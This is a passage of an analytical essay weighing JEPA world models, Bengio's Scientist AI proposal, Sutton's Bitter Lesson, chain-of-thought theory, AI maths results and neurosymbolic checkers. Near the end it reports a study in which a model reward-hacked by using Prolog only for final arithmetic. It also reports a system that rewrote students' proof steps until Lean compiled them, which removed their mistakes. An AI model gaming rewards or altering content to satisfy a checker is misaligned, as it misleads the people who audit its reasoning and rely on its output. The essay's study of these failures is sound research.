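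The trials were small, and the team that built the winning model ran them. Its leads over Octo on the cup tasks are too large to be chance, but the researchers gave the system a lot of help. They moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, a job LeCun wants a higher-level predictor to do. On a simple reaching task, the energy function's minimum was in the right direction but at about half the right distance.

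Assran and colleagues also report that predictions become less accurate over longer sequences, because each one builds on the last. LeCun criticizes language models on similar grounds, because he thinks their errors compound from token to token. Predicting embeddings does not remove the problem, but taking a new picture after every action limits it.

### Newer results and AMI Labs

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), co-written by LeCun, describes the results of earlier JEPA planners as "promising yet still limited". Later models have mostly improved speed and simplicity. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports a planning success rate of 68.9% for LeWorldModel, which LeCun and others released in March 2026, and 74.6% for DINO-WM, an older model that took about four times as long to plan. UniJEPA scored highest, at 75.8%. These figures come from the developers of a competing model,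 so they are not an independent test.

Researchers have also studied whether the embeddings capture what is really happening. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero. The theorem states that under certain conditions, training recovers the true variables behind the images, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a rotation. The variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the data must cover the possible states fairly evenly.

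The three researchers checked this on a simulated arm with two joints. With evenly spread training data, they recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from a program that moved the arm towards goals. This is a serious practical limit because people and robots usually move towards goals too. Tech Times also reports that current models proved brittle on a benchmark from LeCun's group.

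LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that the company had no product or research results of its own at that point. In September its vice-president of world models still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs says on its website that it intends to develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", but the robot results above come from Meta.

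In a further study, published on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. If other researchers confirm this, it will support LeCun's view that training data matters more than size, but it will not show that the small model can do the same tasks as a language model.

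### Language and mathematics

Critics can fairly object that JEPA models have shown far less breadth than language models. Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos in words. According to LeMagIT, *VL-JEPA*, with 1.6 billion parameters, is said to match the best models of about 2 billion on visual understanding while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT adds that matching them is no great feat in itself. Neither result involves writing a long proof or a computer program.

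LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no training, rather than as a collection of skills. His standard example is a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. The definition is reasonable, but JEPA models do not yet meet it much better than their rivals do. V-JEPA 2-AC needed a million hours of video and dozens of hours of robot data to pick up cups with some help.

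A more modest answer is that the two approaches suit different data. Language models could handle text, and JEPA models could handle data from cameras or from the thousand or so sensors in a jet engine. The evidence fits this division quite well, but it falls well short of supporting LeCun's advice that scientists interested in human-level AI should not work on language models at all.

### Safety limits as costs

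LeCun argues that a system that plans is also easier to control. Developers can add guardrail costs, which penalise predicted states that break a safety limit:

total cost = C(ŝ_T) + w × [G(ŝ₁) + … + G(ŝ_T)]

G is zero when a state is within the limit, and w sets how heavily a violation counts. In slides from a colloquium, LeCun (2022) divides the costs into fixed ones, which training cannot change, and trainable ones, which predict the fixed costs of future states. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the part of the system that chooses actions then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated cost. Training can make a language model less likely to choose a dangerous action, but a planner with guardrail costs checks every plan against the limit before it acts.

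The weight w can change which route the planner selects. Suppose a fast route for the robot arm has a task cost of 1 but passes too close to someone's hand, with a violation of 2, while a slow, safe route has a task cost of 6 and no violation. If w is 1, the fast route has a total cost of 3 and the planner selects it. If w is 10, the fast route has a total cost of 21 and the planner selects the safe one. Developers can also rule out violations altogether, but then the robot may find no permitted plan in a crowded room.

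Even an absolute limit applies only to predicted states. If the predictor misplaces a person's hand, the plan can satisfy the limit and the arm can still hit the person. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) concerns a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models, and a planner that misjudges speed can't reliably avoid a moving hand. A standard predictor also outputs only one future, so the planner may miss an unlikely accident. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a variant that represents several possible futures, but researchers had tested it only on toy problems.

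LeCun's design includes a way for the system to act without this check. According to JEPA Wiki, planning can train a faster module that maps observations directly to actions, much as people turn deliberate skills into habits. The module learns from plans that respected the guardrails, but when it acts alone, nothing checks its actions against them. Developers would need to check those actions too.

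Developers also have to compute the guardrail from an embedding, which is as opaque as a language model's internal vectors and has no number labelled "distance to the nearest hand". Defenders can reply that a second network can learn to estimate such quantities from the embedding. The theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero makes this more plausible, because under its conditions a simple linear formula would be enough. However, the low scores on goal-directed data suggest that developers can't count on those conditions in practice.

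People must still choose the cost functions, and it is hard to specify everything they care about. LeCun's supporters could respond that developers of language models face the same difficulty, since they have to decide which answers to reward. An explicit cost function at least lets other people inspect and test the choice. This works better for "keep the robot arm away from people" than for "do not mislead people", which nobody knows how to compute from an embedding.

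The published robot tests provide little evidence about guardrails, because the energy in V-JEPA 2's planner measured only the distance to the goal. Assran and colleagues did set one firm limit, that no single action could move the arm more than about 13 cm. This was easy to enforce because it applied to the command and required no prediction. *LeWAM* (2026), a later paper on robot control with JEPA models, states that physical deployment "requires independent safety mechanisms".

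### Scientist AI

LeCun does not fear that AI will wipe out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, takes the risk seriously and wants to avoid building systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate the probability that statements are true, but would not act.

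The proposed system has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. In outline, the probability of a statement y in a situation x is a weighted average over the theories:

P(y | x) = Σ P(theory) × P(y | x, theory)

Suppose a Scientist AI gives a 70% probability to a theory under which a new drug harms 10% of patients, and a 30% probability to one under which it harms 60%. The probability that the drug harms a given patient is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. This would be an estimate of whether the statement is true, whereas a language model's probability for the word "yes" is an estimate of whether that word comes next. The Scientist AI's estimate would stay moderate when plausible theories disagree.

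Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system to do scientific research, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and build smarter AI more safely. As a check, it could block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. People would still have to define harm and set the threshold, so this approach also has the problem of specification.

The proposed system avoids acting more fully than it avoids generating. Its final output is a probability, but its first part has to generate theories, and a neural network could do much of that work. To keep the system from acquiring goals, the researchers suggest a training objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. They would also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever read its answer, to remove any incentive to choose answers for their effects.

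These measures concern the system's own behaviour and would not stop someone from turning it into an agent. A simple program could use the predictor to find which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio and his colleagues could fairly reply that any good predictor carries this risk, and that it is still safer to start with one that has no goals of its own. Their paper is a research plan and does not test a working system, so it leaves open whether a predictor can become highly capable without acquiring goals.

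## The case for generation

Defenders of language models can reply to critics such as Marcus and LeCun that generating text works, and that it works better as developers add data and computing power. Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, made the general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), before ChatGPT existed. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

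### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton supports this with four cases.

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the structure of the game | Massive search on special hardware, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, used to avoid searching | Search on a large scale and learning from self-play, some 20 years after chess |
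| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, and later deep learning |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions |

He sees the same pattern in each. Researchers build in what they know, which helps in the short term and is personally satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. Eventually somebody overtakes them by scaling up search or learning. Sutton attributes this pattern to computing becoming exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can do little to improve a system except add knowledge, but far more power becomes available soon after a typical project ends. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but working on one leaves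 less time for the other.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton concludes that developers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex, and should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. This argument counts directly against Cyc, which relies on hand-coded knowledge.

Language models fit the pattern quite well. Keller and Eisenmann explain that developers used to train most networks for a single task, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled. Predicting the next token needs no labels, so a model can train on almost any text. Transformers also made much larger training runs practical because they process a whole document at once during training, while earlier recurrent networks had to process it word by word.

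Sutton told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

### What the lesson counts against

That remark conflates hand-written expertise with explicit symbols. The chess case counts against the first but is little evidence against the second. The program that beat Kasparov was symbolic, because it represented positions explicitly and applied stated rules to find the legal moves. It won by searching further than its rivals, and Newell and Simon also thought symbol systems solve problems by search. Scientific American obscures this by describing the winning chess programs as having received lots of game data, but Sutton himself writes that learning played no big role in the 1997 program.

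Critics quoted in the same article also point to Stockfish, today's best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, so the network doesn't have to discover the rules of chess. A defender of Sutton could answer that the rules of chess are short, exact and complete, which is not true of common sense. That is a good argument against Cyc, but it leaves room for symbolic systems in areas where people have already written exact rules, and for systems that learn their rules from data.

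The four cases are also a selective sample. In each, researchers could easily measure success and obtain or generate a lot of data. The cases are weaker evidence about fields where examples are scarce or people disagree about the right answer. Even the vision networks retain some built-in knowledge, including convolution, which applies the same feature detector across the whole image.

Sutton's argument supports learning with lots of computing power, and language models are only one way of doing that. He thinks they are a dead end, according to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* (2025). In the host's summary, his position is that they can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture however far they scale the current one. *The Bitter Lesson* already called for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and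 a model trained on human writing starts with a great deal of what people have discovered.

### Generated text as working memory

A recurrent network updates an internal state after every token, so it can keep a running record of its input. A transformer lacks this running record because it processes the input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, whether there are ten tokens or ten thousand.

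Suppose a row of five cups starts in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A model that must answer at once has to work out the final order in a fixed number of stages, however long the list is, but one that generates intermediate text can write down the order after each swap. It then needs only the previous line and the next swap to write each new line. Swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, swapping the second and third then gives C A B D E, and swapping the first and fifth gives E A B D C. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses the mathematical version of this puzzle, which most researchers believe is too hard for a fixed-depth transformer that answers at once.

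Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how much intermediate text helps. The two most important classes of problem here are TC⁰ and P. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, and as far as anyone knows, it is much larger than TC⁰.

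Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by generating t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

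TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that a transformer can use t intermediate tokens to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol at the machine's current position. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline a method in which the transformer adds up the past moves to find that position, looks for the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, can do this.

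The right side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. The transformer processes n + t tokens and compares each with at most n + t others, which takes about (n + t)² operations. If t grows polynomially in n, so does the number of operations, and the two sides together give exactly P.

Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey includes later results, so the overall picture is now as follows.

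| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

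One of the hardest problems in P is to decide whether a set of Horn clauses, the kind of rule Prolog uses, is consistent when the clauses contain no variables. The result therefore means that a transformer with enough intermediate text can in principle carry out the same kind of rule-based derivation as an inference engine. Without that text, no transformer of this kind can handle every case unless TC⁰ equals P, which nobody has ruled out.

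These theorems establish what a transformer can express with the right weights. They do not show that training will find those weights, or that a trained model will follow the procedure reliably. Merrill and Sabharwal note the first limitation themselves, and their construction also relies on idealised attention, a small change to the standard architecture, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text.

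The required text can also be impractically long. Their method for deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links needs on the order of n² tokens for an input of n tokens, or about 100 million for an input of 10,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can hold. The theory shows that generation can in principle carry out step-by-step reasoning, but it is no reason to trust a particular answer.

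### Symbol-like mechanisms inside language models

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about trained models. Yang and colleagues studied Llama3-70B, whose weights are public, on a simple pattern task. The model might be given "lamp river lamp" and "coin frost coin", followed by "tiger spoon". The pattern is ABA, so the correct next word is "tiger". If the examples were "lamp river river" and "coin frost frost", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "spoon". They picked the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually occur together. The model was right 95% of the time.

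In 1999, Marcus and others tested seven-month-old infants on patterns similar to those in this task and presented the results as evidence that people process symbols.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that select information from earlier tokens. Heads in the early layers convert words into something like the variables A and B, based on which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that the variable stands for in the current example.

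To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different roles. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but it is A in the first phrase and B in the second. They copied the output of particular heads from one run of the model into the other. This shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern, which should not have happened if those heads carried only the word. When the researchers disabled the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

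This is good evidence that the model was doing more than matching familiar phrases, but the experiment covered one model and one very simple task. The copying tests used 20 prompts, all ones the model had answered correctly. The variables were also imperfect because the heads' outputs, unlike the x in a Cyc rule that begins "for any x", retained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on what a problem is about as well as on its form.

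Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar finding in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model went internally from Dallas to Texas to Austin before it wrote anything. They add that researchers can trace such steps only for some kinds of prompt.

Both sides can cite these results as support. Marcus has argued that neural networks need built-in machinery for symbols, and Llama3 was not designed with any. But he and other symbolic researchers have also argued that abstract reasoning requires some kind of symbols, and training seems to have produced them.

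In a follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) examined when this happens by training small networks from scratch on the same patterns. They swapped the internal representation of A for that of B and checked whether the network changed its answer accordingly. Among networks that had just learned the task, the swap never worked with a vocabulary of 50 tokens but nearly always worked with 500 or more. Much longer training produced the symbolic mechanism in the small-vocabulary networks too. Even a plain network without attention developed it when the data were varied enough, which fits Sutton's view that researchers overrate clever design.

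Li and Webb's other main result is less favorable to generation. They trained some networks on data in which each token appeared only as A or only as B. These networks scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, because they had learned which tokens go where instead of the rule. The ordinary test scores alone would not have revealed this. The small networks also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama3, the heads that infer the rule from an example.

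### The record in mathematics

The most impressive evidence for generation comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%.

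OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September with 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated. Later that month, Astra solved the last remaining problem that no model had solved.

The scores at the start and end of this record are not strictly comparable. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Some correct early answers may have been marked wrong. But these errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been faulty, a model that solved all the other problems would have scored 58%, far above the early score of 5%.

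Astra has also produced new mathematics. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's August 2026 announcement. The results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about certain groups, and an improved bound on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Astra then wrote each argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. As thezvi points out, a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the formal statement matches the original problem.

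These results refute several sceptical claims. One is that a system trained to predict the next token can't do multi-step mathematics. Another is that language models only recombine text they have seen. The models solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions can't have been in the training data. The results also support Keller and Eisenmann's view that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing.

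Claims about reliability hold up much better. Scientific American's November 2025 article stated that neural networks "can't reliably answer questions beyond the scope of their training data". Astra has answered such questions, but ten published successes do not show how reliably it does so. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. He did not say how many, or whether the model recognised its failures or produced convincing false proofs. Epoch's next test could provide a better estimate. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a fixed list of 68 open problems that models must prove or disprove within a set budget, so failures will count too.

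Mathematics also suits generation unusually well, because people or programs can often check an answer conclusively. Success in mathematics does not carry over evenly to other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. External evaluators quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* argue that opaque testing makes Astra's reliability hard to judge.

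FrontierMath scores do not measure whether a model marks its guesses as guesses or gives its sources, as Lenat and Marcus require. A model that solves 42 of 43 problems might present its one wrong answer as confidently as the rest, and a doctor or an insurer without an answer key could not tell which answer was wrong.

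## The case for pairing a generator with a symbolic checker

A doctor or an insurer who doesn't have the correct answers to compare against could still use a language model safely if another program caught its mistakes. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems propose such a pairing, in which a neural network generates answers or interprets the question, and a symbolic program checks the answers or does the reasoning.

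Belle and Marcus argue from the weaknesses of each approach that combining logic with neural networks is probably necessary for progress, though not sufficient. Logic alone is hard to apply because people can rarely write down everything an application needs and few statements hold without exception. Neural networks can process images and sound, which logic handles badly, but they need a lot of data, do not easily take in expert knowledge, and may give answers that break a known constraint.

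Lenat and Marcus end their paper with several ways to connect a language model to Cyc. Cyc could reject the model's false statements, supply common-sense sentences to train it on, draw further conclusions from a conversation and give reasons for an answer. The model could translate English into Cyc's language and draft new entries for its knowledge base. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, promotes a similar combination. Amazon's cloud business sells a tool that converts a company's written policy into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them.

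### Proposing and checking

In a propose-and-check system, a generator produces a candidate answer and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again, often with the checker's error message added to its input.

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The model proposes 89 and 91. The checker multiplies them, gets 8,099 and rejects the answer. The model then proposes 83 and 97, which do give 8,051, so the checker accepts them. The checker only has to multiply, which is much easier than finding the factors.

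The checker determines how far a user can trust an accepted answer, while the generator determines which questions get one. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right only 5% of the time would find the answer within 50 attempts in about 92% of cases if its attempts were independent. If the model has no chance of producing a correct answer, even a perfect checker can only reject its attempts. In practice, one model's attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less than the 92% figure suggests.

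An imperfect checker does the most damage when the generator is weak. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 5% and f at just 1%, about 16% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Lenat and Marcus describe a similar design that Cycorp used in a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical software proposed links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many were noise. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as a mutation near a gene whose protein eventually interferes with the bones. Each chain implied other findings, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could look up in patient records. This check was important because a plausible chain built from default rules doesn't prove the link. Explaining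 a proposed link was far faster than having Cyc search for causal chains unguided.

The best-known early examples come from Google DeepMind. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that makes geometric deductions. AlphaProof uses a language model to guide a search through proofs written in Lean. In 2024 the company announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

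### Translating and solving

In a translate-and-solve system, the model converts a question into logic or code, and a solver works out the answer. Belle and Marcus give the example of asking ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. ChatGPT might get this wrong by itself, but an extension can turn the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers factual and mathematical questions. Logic-LM, a research system from 2023, translates puzzles into logical formulas and passes them to a solver.

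The solver takes the translation as given, so a mistake in it can carry through to the answer. Lenat and Marcus describe GPT-3's attempt to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a certain date in 2022. The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but in the formula the date touched the object, and nothing stood for "you". A program with a rule that dates can't touch things could catch this error, but a mistranslation that produces a sensible-looking rule is harder to catch.

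Suppose a hospital guideline reads "A patient with this infection may receive amoxicillin unless the patient is allergic to penicillin". Maria has the infection and the allergy, so the knowledge base contains Infection(Maria) and Allergic(Maria). A faithful translation of the guideline is

∀x ((Infection(x) ∧ ¬Allergic(x)) → MayReceive(x))

but the model leaves out the exception:

∀x (Infection(x) → MayReceive(x))

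The solver then reasons as follows:

1. Infection(Maria), from the record.
2. Infection(Maria) → MayReceive(Maria), from the rule with Maria substituted for x.
3. MayReceive(Maria), by modus ponens.

Every step is valid, so any proof checker would accept the derivation. The allergy is in the knowledge base, but no rule refers to it. Someone who compared the rule with the guideline would quickly notice the mistake.

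Even a correct rule can fail if the model translates the facts badly. Maria's record might say that she got hives after taking penicillin, and the model might store this as PenicillinReaction(Maria) instead of Allergic(Maria). Prolog assumes a statement is false if it cannot derive it, so it would conclude that she has no allergy and may receive the drug. The word "unless" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the guideline forbids the drug for allergic patients, or only that it does not give permission for them to receive it, and the translator has to decide which.

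### How often translation goes wrong

Researchers have measured translation errors mainly in mathematics. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning. One of its examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false because an empty set has no points at which to attain a maximum.

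Lean offers some protection here because nobody can prove the false version from true premises. The amoxicillin rule lacks this protection because the solver uses it as a premise without proving it.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted its form and two language models judged that it kept the meaning. The gap between these two criteria is best documented for a system that could use tools, including Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% also passed the judges.

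The 29.5-point gap probably overstates the error rate, because the judges rejected some faithful translations. For two models, a further review classed only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. For six systems, however, it confirmed that at least 78% of the gap was real. Access to Lean's feedback greatly increased the number of translations that Lean could compile, but nearly half of that gain failed the test for preserving meaning.

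*LeanSide* (2026) shows one way feedback can distort a translation. The system translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, nearly a fifth. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean could not process the faulty step, so the software kept revising the translation until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake. The model did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

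Translating the logic back into English can help a user spot that "anyone with this infection may receive amoxicillin" lacks an exception. But the second translation can be wrong too. In three of the *LeanSide* cases, both translations contained errors.

### What Lean proofs cover

Lean checks each proof with a small program called the kernel. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that a file that passes contains a proof of the exact statement written in it, given the definitions and axioms it uses. This guarantee is much stronger than most readers of a long proof could give.

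*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) gives a good example of the benefit. A mathematician had several AI systems review a paper independently, then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to convert it into Lean, which took eight days of continuous work. The reviews had missed gaps in two of the arguments, which the conversion exposed on the second day. The model then repaired the arguments and their Lean versions.

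Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the published theorem, a limit that thezvi raised about OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model wrote the Lean versions only after people had used it to turn its arguments into manuscripts. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the repository lists no uses of "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, in the main formal results. It treats the connection between each manuscript and its Lean version as essential to any assessment.

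OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so most of the problems led to no published result. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors.

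Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. A faithful Lean version would have exposed the error, but it would not have established whether a result was new or important. Techno-Science lists both among the questions for specialists.

OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A preprint discussed in *Studying proof data with proof theory* argues that parts of the written proof, including an estimate involving pressure, do not match their versions in Lean, a proof checker. The preprint does not claim that the written proof is wrong, but if the mismatch is real, Lean has not checked those parts as written.

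Defenders of formal checking can reply that it leaves people with far less to read. In another collection of AI-written results, Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements a person had to check made up only a small fraction of the proof the kernel verified. This advantage depends on short, precise statements, which mathematicians usually have, but a hospital guideline may need as much interpretation as the case it applies to.

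### Models that write Prolog

Some researchers want models to write their reasoning in Prolog so that people can inspect it. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters (internal numbers) on school-level word problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and varied the instructions and the rewards. The table shows three versions, each of which could try up to 20 times, stopping once an attempt returned a number.

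| Instructions | Main rewards | Correct answers | Programs with Prolog structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out numbered steps | Correct answer and valid format | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| Turn every number into a named fact | Also similarity to a reference program | 73.60% | 92.53% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | Also structure, with a penalty for writing in the answer directly | 87.73% | 91.47% |

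A program had the required structure if it defined at least one rule or fact and used at least one arithmetic constraint. The most accurate version of the model almost never wrote such a program. It reasoned in ordinary text and used Prolog only for the final calculation, so the program showed very little of how the model had reached its answer. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model earned its reward without doing the symbolic reasoning the reward was supposed to encourage.

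They conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, which is how easily a person can check the reasoning. It seems that the trade-off can be small, since the version in the last row solved only eight fewer of the 375 problems than the most accurate one. But its programs scored only 26 for similarity in meaning to the reference solutions, compared with 62 for the version in the second row, so they may be harder to follow. The structural test is also weak, because a program can pass it and still represent the wrong problem.

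Legal and administrative rules are a harder test. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which a solver then ran. In some Prolog trials, the researchers gave the model worked examples. The table shows two models' results on the hardest questions.

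| Task | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
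| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others use macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two possible answers. Each hard set has only 28 to 80 questions, and the margins of error often exceed 10 points in either direction.

Prolog helped both models with housing law and hurt both on yes-or-no tax questions. The most striking improvement, Claude's score of 85.8% on baggage fees, seems to come from the worked examples, because Prolog without them was no better than a direct answer. The researchers gave no examples when testing direct answers, so the score is weak evidence for Prolog itself.

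Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran without problems. Dou and colleagues examined cases that three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3, failed on every attempt. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 93% of these cases. In questions about tax owed, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as someone's filing status. In questions about baggage fees, it was a numerical error. Since Prolog can do the arithmetic, these numerical errors probably came from the formulas the models wrote.

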